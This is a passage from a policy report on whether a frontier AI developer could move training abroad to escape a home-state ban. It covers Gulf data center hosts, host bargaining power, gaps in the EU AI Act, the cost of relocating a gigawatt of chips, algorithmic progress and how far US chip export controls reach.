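Export bans and asset freezes work best on a company that is still at home. Once a project has escaped them, the needs that made leaving difficult may also make it harder to reach. A frontier project needs a huge site, scarce chips and a great deal of money, so if it has found all of these abroad, a government there has probably helped it. In the gambling case, Britain mostly had to deal with bookmakers, but a home state that wanted to stop training at a gigawatt site abroad would have to deal with the government that supplied the land and power. The project might also have no customers at home to cut off.

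### Countries that could host a gigawatt site

A country needs little more than a licensing office and good internet connections to host betting firms, so many host countries are small. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that American restrictions on online betting broke trade rules. It won, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to withhold trade benefits worth up to $21 million a year from the United States, but the United States kept its restrictions.

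Few countries could supply a gigawatt site quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) compared ten countries as locations for a 100-megawatt AI data center. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came first and the United States second, largely because big projects there get power soonest. Finland, Canada and India would overtake the United States if projects there took a year longer. France and Australia have plans for gigawatt sites, but these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. A gigawatt is the whole output of a typical nuclear power plant, and a five-gigawatt cluster would use more power than London, according to Phillips-Robins.

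The UAE is planning a cluster of that size. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the two governments agreed on. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full campus's power use at a quarter of the country's current demand. The company in charge, G42, is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who is the president's brother, so a foreign government that pressured G42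 would in effect be pressuring the state.

Saudi Arabia has larger plans but less under construction. Humain, the state-backed AI company, aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *nowhere to hide* in the newsletter powershiftchronicles. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports the latest state loans. One pays for chips that use about 25 megawatts and the other for grid connections of up to a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The country is preparing power well before it has the chips. American companies are already customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands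 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) mentions 50 megawatts for one it does not name.

China would be the hardest host for the United States to pressure, but it has few advanced chips to spare. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, which is in Tennessee.

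The Gulf states are rich, but they can resist some home states better than others. The UAE got access to Nvidia chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, and the United States attaches license conditions to the chips. The Abu Dhabi site is also near an air base that hosts American troops. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an article published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the Iran war, calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence", in which American companies want Gulf energy and capital, while Gulf states need American technology. China could supply them instead, with less advanced chips but fewer restrictions.

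A Gulf state would therefore take a large risk by sheltering a project that Washington wanted to stop. It would risk much less by refusing a similar request from Britain, which does not control its supply of chips and does much less to defend it. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) suggests that the Gulf could become the world's third center of computing, after the United States and China, but aligned with American firms. That might suit a developer fleeing a European rule, but probably not one fleeing an American rule.

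The war has made the region less attractive, though perhaps not to a developer with no choice. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Emirati government will now probably spread the later phases of its campus across the country, and is considering putting some buildings underground. Phillips-Robins estimates that a long war could leave a data center in the UAE worth 7.8 percent less than one in the United States, instead of 3.5 percent more. A developer that could not legally train at home would probably care more about getting a site at all than about that difference.

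### How bargaining power passes to the host

A host government may become harder to deal with once the site exists. Raymond Vernon, who studied relations between governments and multinational companies, described this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* in 1971, using mines and other natural resource projects as examples. He called it the obsolescing bargain. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) follows the idea through Vernon's later books.

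Before a company invests, it can choose between countries, and governments compete for it with subsidies and tax cuts. After it has built a mine, it cannot take the mine away. It has lost its best threat, which was to invest somewhere else, so the government can ask for higher taxes, more local jobs or a share of the technology, and the original deal becomes obsolete.

A data center puts a developer in a similar position. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper for a longer research project, warns that a host country could gain leverage over the United States if important training sites were there, because moving them would be slow and expensive. The host's laws might also let it demand data or change how a company operates. The paper also covers the risks of physical attack and of theft or sabotage by spies and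 insiders. Brookings was considering sites that the American government might approve. A project that had left against that government's wishes would face the same risks, and the two governments would probably have no agreement about how to handle them.

Leicht argues more bluntly that a host can switch the site off. He offers this as a reason for allied democracies to attract American developers. If a developer broke a contract to supply a country with its latest models, that country could shut down the developer's local data center. A host with a tenth of the world's inference capacity could push up prices elsewhere by taking it offline, much as oil producers can by withholding a small share of supply. Leicht thinks developers would accept the risk because any government can already switch off the data centers on its territory.

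But a host that can switch off a site can also stop a dangerous training run. If the host agrees with the home state about the danger, it could end the project with one decision, which is much simpler than blocking thousands of gamblers. If the host wants the model for itself, the home state has to offer or threaten something that matters more to the host. The host could also demand a lot in return, since it would know how badly the home state wanted the training to stop.

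The bargain appears to shift more slowly outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power helped explain relations between the companies and their hosts, but it did not steadily pass to the hosts. Where technology kept changing and a company's plants depended on one another across borders, the shift was very slow, and the company sometimes gained power. A government that took over such a factory would lose access to the parent company's research, and its products would soon be outdated.

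Frontier AI looks more like Kobrin's changing industries than like a copper mine. IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost, Phillips-Robins reports, and operators replace it every three to six years. A host that seized a site would need the developer's engineers immediately and chip suppliers again fairly soon, so it has good reason to treat a commercial developer fairly. This dependence is less of a safeguard against a forbidden training run, which could finish within months, long before the chips became obsolete. If the engineers were willing to stay, the host could do serious damage without replacing the equipment.

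### How states reached offshore firms through their customers

Home states often did not need the host state's help to regulate betting firms and crypto exchanges. They could apply their laws according to where the customer was, as Britain did in 2014. A foreign firm could still ignore such a law, so states also regulated the local businesses that connected it to its customers.

Payments are the clearest example. The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 prohibited betting businesses from accepting most kinds of payment for illegal online bets, and required regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking real-money bets from Americans when the law came into force. Its servers and licence were abroad, but its players needed American banks to pay it.

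The home state can also restrict advertising. A betting firm needs new gamblers, and the broadcasters, websites and sports clubs that carry its advertisements are often in the home state. British law makes it an offence to advertise unlicensed gambling. A firm facing these limits can get a licence, leave the market, or carry on with fewer customers and worse ways to pay. Its managers may also have to avoid countries that could arrest them. Binance pleaded guilty in the United States in 2023 to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion and leave the American market. But its large business in China after the 2021 ban shows that a lot of trade can continue when customers are determined and have other ways to pay.

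None of this works against a developer that uses a model only for its own research. Its investors could still be within reach, unless the host government was paying, which is at least possible in the Gulf. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. They would be investing in an American company, which the American government can easily reach, but the same amount could pay for a large project in the Gulf.

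### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the same weakness, because most of its rules for developers of general-purpose models apply only when they place a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and separately exempts scientific research and systems used only for military or national security purposes.

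The Act covers some internal use. Recital 97, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, says the model rules should not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. The Act would therefore probably cover a developer that secretly used a new model to run a service for European customers, but not one that used it only to design its next model.

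The rules for AI systems, meaning complete applications rather than the models inside them, go further. Using one's own system in the EU can count as putting it into service, and the Act can apply to a foreign system if people in the EU use its output. But the strictest duties apply to systems with listed purposes, such as hiring or policing, and AI research is not listed. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research might therefore avoid most of the Act without leaving Europe.

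Developers that do intend to sell face some duties earlier. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is normally 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it goes on sale, but only if the developer wants the European market. The EU could ban certain kinds of training regardless of what the developer did with the result, but enforcing the ban abroad would require the host country's cooperation or some other chokepoint.

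### Whether a frontier developer can live without customers

One reply is that today's developers could not survive for long by using their models only internally. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million, so it was relying on investors even with the revenue from all its customers. A government that can cut such a company off from its largest market and frighten its investors has a lot of power over it.

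That power probably works best as a threat before the company leaves. Afterward, the company could keep training until its cash ran out or its computing suppliers cut it off. The $895 billion is also more than a relocated project would need. The commitments cover years of growth, including computers to serve customers, and a project abroad might abandon many of those contracts. It could perhaps manage with one large site. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion, which a wealthy state could afford but which is far beyond most groups of engineers.

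A project could also earn money from a model without selling access to it, for example by using it to design drugs or write software. The home state could try to block those products, but it might not know that a particular drug company had used the forbidden model. The project's customers would still give the state some power over it, but much less than the state has over a company whose product is a chatbot.

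State money does not always make a project independent either. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its data centers, and that the Gulf projects depend on international partners such as OpenAI. If those partners withdrew, a Gulf government might have the buildings and electricity for a frontier project but lack people who know how to run one.

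### Which projects each view describes

The comparison with offshore betting works well for some AI projects and badly for others, depending mostly on who pays for the project and who uses the model.

| Kind of project | What the home state can still cut off or threaten | Compared with an offshore betting firm |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that trains abroad and sells at home | Customers, payments, investors and remaining offices | Easier to reach |
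| A developer that lives on private investment and sells nothing | Investors and banks | Harder at first, easier as its money runs out |
| A project that the host state funds for its own use | Mainly the host's trade, security and supply of technology | Harder, unless the host depends on the home state |

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the first row and would probably stay there if they moved, because they need the revenue. People who think an escaped project would be easy to reach are right about companies like these. A developer in the second row would have to persuade investors to defy a powerful government and pay for a model it could not sell. A few investors might agree if they expected the ban to end or the model to become extremely valuable.

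The other side is right about the case in the third row, which needs no customers and might never have started as a relocated company. A host could hire some of the engineers, use a site it had already built and treat the work as a national project. The host's relationship with the home state would then matter more than any rule about the developer. The United States could threaten to cut off a Gulf government's chips and military protection. Britain forced offshore bookmakers to get licences, but here it would have to ask Washington for help.

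## Whether the size of training ties it to one place

A relocated project needs somewhere to train, whoever pays for it, and its data centers should be much harder to move than a bookmaker's servers. How much harder depends on whether the project would need to replace everything it had at home.

### The largest sites in late 2026

A common measure of a data center's size is its IT power, the electrical capacity that serves its computing hardware but not its cooling. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had 1,037 megawatts, and the Abilene site in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

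The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. So the order of the top two sites is uncertain, but both probably have a capacity of around a gigawatt.

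Sites are expected to get larger. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle 1,925. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips also do more calculations per watt. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much more powerful than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

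Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the sites were unfinished and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing until the whole facility, including its cooling, can draw a gigawatt. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, so reaching a gigawatt of IT power takes somewhat longer.

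The first buildings open much sooner. By October 2025, Colossus 2 had computing capacity equivalent to about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about eight months after the site first appears in Epoch AI's records. Even so, these sites are major construction projects. Abilene covers 875 acres, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and will cost about $32 billion with its equipment, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

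### Why training needs chips close together

A betting site or crypto exchange may also run on many servers, but its servers can handle different customers' requests while exchanging only small messages. The owner can rent space in ordinary data centers and add servers as the business grows. Bitcoin mining machines use far more power, but they too work almost independently.

In training, all the chips work on one model. Developers split each batch of data among groups of chips. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups combine their results before starting on the next batch. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the chips within a group hold different parts of it and exchange intermediate results while they process a batch. If one link is slow, thousands of chips may have to wait for it.

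Distance slows communication between chips even within one site. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta joined more than 100,000 chips across several nearby buildings. Compared with a message within one rack, a message took 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore used the fastest links for the exchanges that chips could not do in the background.

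The Swiss team that trained the Apertus model also found that communication limited it more than the chips' raw speed did. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that, after a lot of tuning, the team achieved about 80 percent of the ideal speed-up with 4,096 chips. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues simulated a run split between two sites in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026). With one common way of dividing the work, the chips were almost always busy when the sites were less than 10 kilometers apart, but spent more time waiting as the distance grew. All four researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fiber and has an interest in selling faster links.

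The need for short links also limits which buildings a developer can use. A standard Nvidia rack packs 72 chips into a cabinet about two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling as well as floor space.

Developers increasingly use models to generate training data or have them practice tasks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that this work is easier to divide than the initial training on text.

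The size of training ties a developer to a site with enough power and a willing government, but that site need not be in its home country. Epoch AI argues that companies choose sites mainly for their power supply and that distance from customers hardly matters. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

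### Moving one gigawatt of computing

Suppose a developer trains on 1 gigawatt of IT power at home and wants the same capacity in another country. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a formula for estimating how many chips that means. It divides the site's IT power by the power of one chip times an overhead of 1.74, which allows for memory, networking and other equipment. For chips that use 1.2 kilowatts each:

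1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 480,000 chips

A gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips would fill about 6,650 racks. Judging by Colossus 2, those chips would have the computing capacity of about 1.2 million H100s.

Epoch AI's cost model estimates $38 billion for a site of this size, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The model uses the same cost per gigawatt everywhere, although hardware prices, wages and tax breaks differ between countries. The $30 billion price of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is consistent with the model if that gigawatt includes the power used for cooling.

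The developer could ship its existing chips, buy new ones or rent capacity that is already running.

| Route | Cost | Time until training restarts | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the chips | About $12 billion for a new site, plus the move | About 1 to 3.6 years from bare land; perhaps five months in a finished building with power | The chips' owner, the home state, the host state and a power supplier |
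| Buy new chips | About $38 billion | About 1 to 3.6 years | Chip suppliers and their governments, the host state, a power supplier and investors |
| Rent capacity abroad | At least $2 billion for 100 days | Very little if the capacity is free | The site's owner, its existing tenants, the host state and sometimes the United States |

Shipping looks cheap because the developer already has $26 billion worth of equipment, but it may not own that equipment. Anthropic could not move the equipment out of New Carlisle without Amazon's agreement, and OpenAI would need Oracle's agreement at Abilene. Meta and SpaceXAI own their largest sites, so they would not have this problem. All four companies would also face the export controls that Redwood Research describes.

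The chips would also stand idle during the move. Over a working life of three to six years, $26 billion of equipment loses roughly $360 million to $720 million in value each month. The quickest option would be to move into a finished building that already has power and cooling. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between completing a building's roof and starting operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

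If the developer had to build a new site, it could keep using the chips at home in the meantime, at least for work the government still allowed. By the time the site was ready, though, the chips might not be worth shipping, because the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, $26 billion would buy more than twice as much after 2.1 years.

Buying new chips avoids both the owner's veto and the idle months, but the developer has to pay the full $38 billion. Epoch AI estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. An order 26 times as large would be much harder to fill, since it would equal about 6 percent of all the AI computing capacity that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The developer would also be competing with America's biggest technology companies, which Phillips-Robins expected to spend about $670 billion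 on computing clusters in 2026.

The chips could arrive while the building went up, so the site would probably still determine the date. Power is often the slowest part. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that American builders finish the shell in 18 to 24 months but wait an average of four years for power. A developer can shorten the wait by burning natural gas on site, as the one at Abilene did at first.

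Some possible hosts have little power to spare. A gigawatt is about 3 percent of Britain's average electricity generation, and cooling would add to that. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough forecast that data centers could absorb almost half of Ireland's generation by 2030. A government in that position might refuse another gigawatt of demand even if it liked the project.

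Renting is the fastest route because the site is already built. The rent would be negotiated, but the cost model gives an estimate of the minimum. An owner that wrote off its computing equipment over four years and the rest of the site over fifteen would need about $7.3 billion a year, or $2 billion for 100 days, before electricity, interest and profit. A developer that wanted only one training run could therefore pay about a twentieth of the cost of building.

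Finding a whole gigawatt to rent abroad would be difficult. In Epoch AI's figures from June 2026, the largest foreign site was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, which was due to have about 490,000 H100-equivalents by October. Stargate UAE was due to have 250,000 by December. Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000, and a site that Microsoft uses in Sines, Portugal, had 32,000. Together, the four would provide about 70 percent of the capacity in the example. There may be others, since Epoch AI's database covers only about half of the world's AI computing, but its researchers look for the largest sites first.

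A developer that rents computing also needs a provider that its home government cannot pressure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so a developer trying to escape an American rule could not rely on any of them, even for a site in Indonesia.

### How much computing one training run needs

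The example assumes that the developer has to replace a whole gigawatt. But finishing one forbidden model may take only part of that capacity, because a large site usually does several jobs at once, including serving customers.

The Johor site shows what a smaller amount could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and Epoch AI assumes that a large training run achieves about 30 percent of the maximum. If one developer had the whole site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it could perform:

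490,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about five times as much computing as xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 need about ten times as much computing as Grok 4 did, and the Johor site would take around 200 days to complete one. Growth may have been slower, because Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing.

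A developer could therefore attempt a run close to the frontier at a single existing foreign site, if the owner would rent it the whole site. That would be difficult to arrange, because a site this valuable usually has other tenants, who would have to leave. But Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so a project with enough money might outbid some of the other users.

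Developers can also spread training over linked sites, with some loss of efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that a run across 23 purpose-built sites would take at most about 5 percent longer. However, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a small run on three supercomputers produced a clearly worse model than a run on one. Split training would also still need at least as many chips in total, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power for them.

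### The falling cost of a given capability

Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability, because they find better training methods and data. If training a model requires a gigawatt site today, training an equally capable one next year will require a smaller site, though how much smaller is very uncertain.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the American AI safety organization MIRI, suggests that the fall might be 60-fold. That figure is a subjectively weighted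 average of trends among the models that reached each capability level with the least computing so far.

The table applies the three rates to the 480,000 chips in the example, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 160,000 | 53,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 48,000 | 4,800 |
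| MIRI | 60 times | 8,000 | About 130 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, building a gigawatt site seems a poor way to escape a ban. Construction takes 2.1 years, and a threefold yearly fall would cut the computing needed to about a tenth in that time. A developer that only wanted to reach the banned capability could wait and rent 100 megawatts, or less than 10 megawatts at Epoch AI's tenfold rate.

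The faster estimates may not apply to a relocated project. Models that take little computing to train often learn from the output of stronger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing. If a ban took effect before anyone had trained the dangerous model, a relocated project would have no such model to copy.

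Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper Epoch AI discusses, compares an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in a tiny run, but 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. If most progress is like this, small projects benefit less from it. New methods may also be hard to find without large computers to test them on, so a ban that most developers obeyed could slow the fall in the computing needed for training.

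How long size remains an obstacle also depends on the government's reason for the ban. If it wants to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, size becomes less of an obstacle every year. If it mainly wants to stop a relocated project from taking the lead, size could remain an obstacle for much longer. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and a project in rented rooms could not keep up.

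Better estimates would have to come partly from developers, because outsiders often do not know how much computing went into a model. Existing estimates also largely leave out the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Developers could fill these gaps by publishing the total computing used for each model, including the computing used to generate data, and by giving successive models the same tests. The tests would need to cover the abilities that a ban was meant to prevent, since the amount of computing needed for these may fall faster or slower than the amount needed for general ability.

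Larger experiments would help too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated compute savings at 10²³ operations from runs of at most 10¹⁸, which are a hundred thousand times smaller. Researchers could repeat the comparison at a more realistic size and vary the training data as well as the method. It would be even better evidence if a small developer matched last year's best models without training on any stronger model's output.

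How quickly the computing needed to train a given model falls makes a large difference within a few years. If it halves each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a model that takes a gigawatt to train today would take 125 megawatts in three years. If it falls tenfold each year, the same model would take one megawatt, or about seven racks.

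## Whether chip export controls follow a project abroad

A project could probably find seven racks of chips somewhere, but for a gigawatt's worth it has to buy or rent from a handful of companies, almost all of which depend on American technology. The United States uses this dependence to claim authority over AI chips in other countries, including chips that foreign companies made in foreign factories. No home state had similar leverage over the brokers, crypto exchanges and betting firms that moved abroad. But the American controls now mostly target China, and they are much better at preventing new deliveries than at stopping a project from using chips it already has.

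### How American law covers chips in other countries

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include the "sending or taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner". The definition does not mention a sale, so a developer that ships its own chips to its own building in Abu Dhabi has exported them. If the chips pass through a third country, the law still treats the shipment as an export to the final destination. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, according to the regulation text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

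Most AI chips do not start their journey in the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. American law covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced AI chip made abroad is subject to American law in either of two cases:

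- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The chip comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or that has an essential piece of equipment which is.

One essential machine made with American technology is enough to bring chips under the US rule, even if it only tests them. The designer, manufacturer and buyer could all be foreign. An earlier version of the rule applied only to chips bound for certain countries, or for companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule for advanced chips now applies worldwide.

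A chip can be subject to American law without needing a licence. Licences are currently required for three groups of countries, including China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and since November for five more. France, Britain and Japan are on neither list, so an American developer could ship its chips to France today without a licence. Redwood Research is right that this would be an export, but the government would have to impose a licence requirement before it could use export law to block the shipment. It could impose one through a letter to the company, like the one Anthropic received in June, or by adding France to the list.

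An AI project can choose another host, but the new host would have to get its chips from the same few suppliers. The businesses in the earlier cases had no such dependence. A London broker did not need anything that only Sweden could provide, Huobi could buy ordinary servers anywhere, and a bookmaker that lost its licence in Gibraltar could apply in Alderney or the Isle of Man.

Britain has no such power over chips, but it could ask Taiwan or the Netherlands for help, as well as the United States. Taiwan could also disrupt the supply because TSMC is based there, and so could the Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

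### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. It took effect three days later, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual notice (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). By comparison, Britain took about two years to get from a draft bill to its new gambling licences.

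The first part of the rule deals with remote access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data center needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is based, although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centers in those countries.

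Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A gigawatt site has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, so the threshold is far below what frontier training needs. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

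If a data center takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a licence. Data centers that already had these customers when the Bureau published the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". So the threatened penalty is the loss of later chips, and the existing ones would keep running.

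The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The two large Asian sites a relocated project might want to rent, in Johor and Batam, are both in listed countries. Under the present rule, an American developer could move its own chips to Malaysia without a licence, because companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sender reports the shipment.

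A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in countries that face licence requirements to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls, and the rule gives these designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Gulf state that tried to avoid Nvidia by ordering chips of its own design from TSMC would probably face this restriction.

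None of these provisions is aimed at developers escaping an American safety rule. A company that had moved its headquarters to Paris could still rent the whole Johor site, because France is not under an arms embargo. But the American government now ties the supply of chips to who uses them remotely, much as Britain tied its gambling licences to where the gambler was. Officials could probably write a similar rule to stop a particular developer.

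### What a licence can demand of a host

When an export requires a licence, the US government can attach conditions to it. In January 2026 it set terms for sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. It also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers, or at most a third of the combined total. The law firm Pillsbury reports that an independent US laboratory must test samples of the chips and that the buyer must keep the chips physically secure.

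The US government could use similar terms to control who trains models in Abu Dhabi. It could require the operator to name its large customers, keep records of their computing and refuse service to any developer under an American ban. The UAE accepted broader political terms to get its chips, so such conditions seem realistic. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a system for approving data centers in advance, which gives a host a reason to maintain a good compliance record.

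Under the November rule, host governments as well as companies could face penalties. If a country tolerates evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider restricting imports from that country, requiring more licences for chips, or lowering the country's status under American export rules. It could also put companies and people there on its trade blacklist. These measures don't depend on a project having customers, so they could matter even for a project that the host government funds and reserves for its own use.

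Chip export controls depend on the host country wanting more chips later, and a government that thinks one training run will give it a decisive advantage may be willing to lose the next shipment.

### American companies that run data centers abroad

The United States can also act through its own companies. International law generally lets a state regulate its nationals abroad, including companies, so the US government could order Microsoft to refuse a customer in Portugal. Unlike export controls, which stop chips before they arrive, such an order can affect machines that are already running.

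In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this would be possible. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and checking the data by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with known investments of $360 billion. They also recorded which company ran each data center or provided its cloud services.

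American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. However, Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. The table shows how much this affects the result.

| Operator | Share of all investment | Share where the operator is known |
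|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 75% |
| Chinese | 5% | 8% |
| Local, outside China | 11% | 17% |
| Unknown | 36% | Not counted |

Only 16 percent of the investment has a known operator that is not American, so the paper's discussion wrongly implies that 52 percent is beyond the reach of American operators. The paper's figure of 53 percent for foreign operators is also a little high, because it includes Chinese companies running data centers in China. Without those it is about 49 percent.

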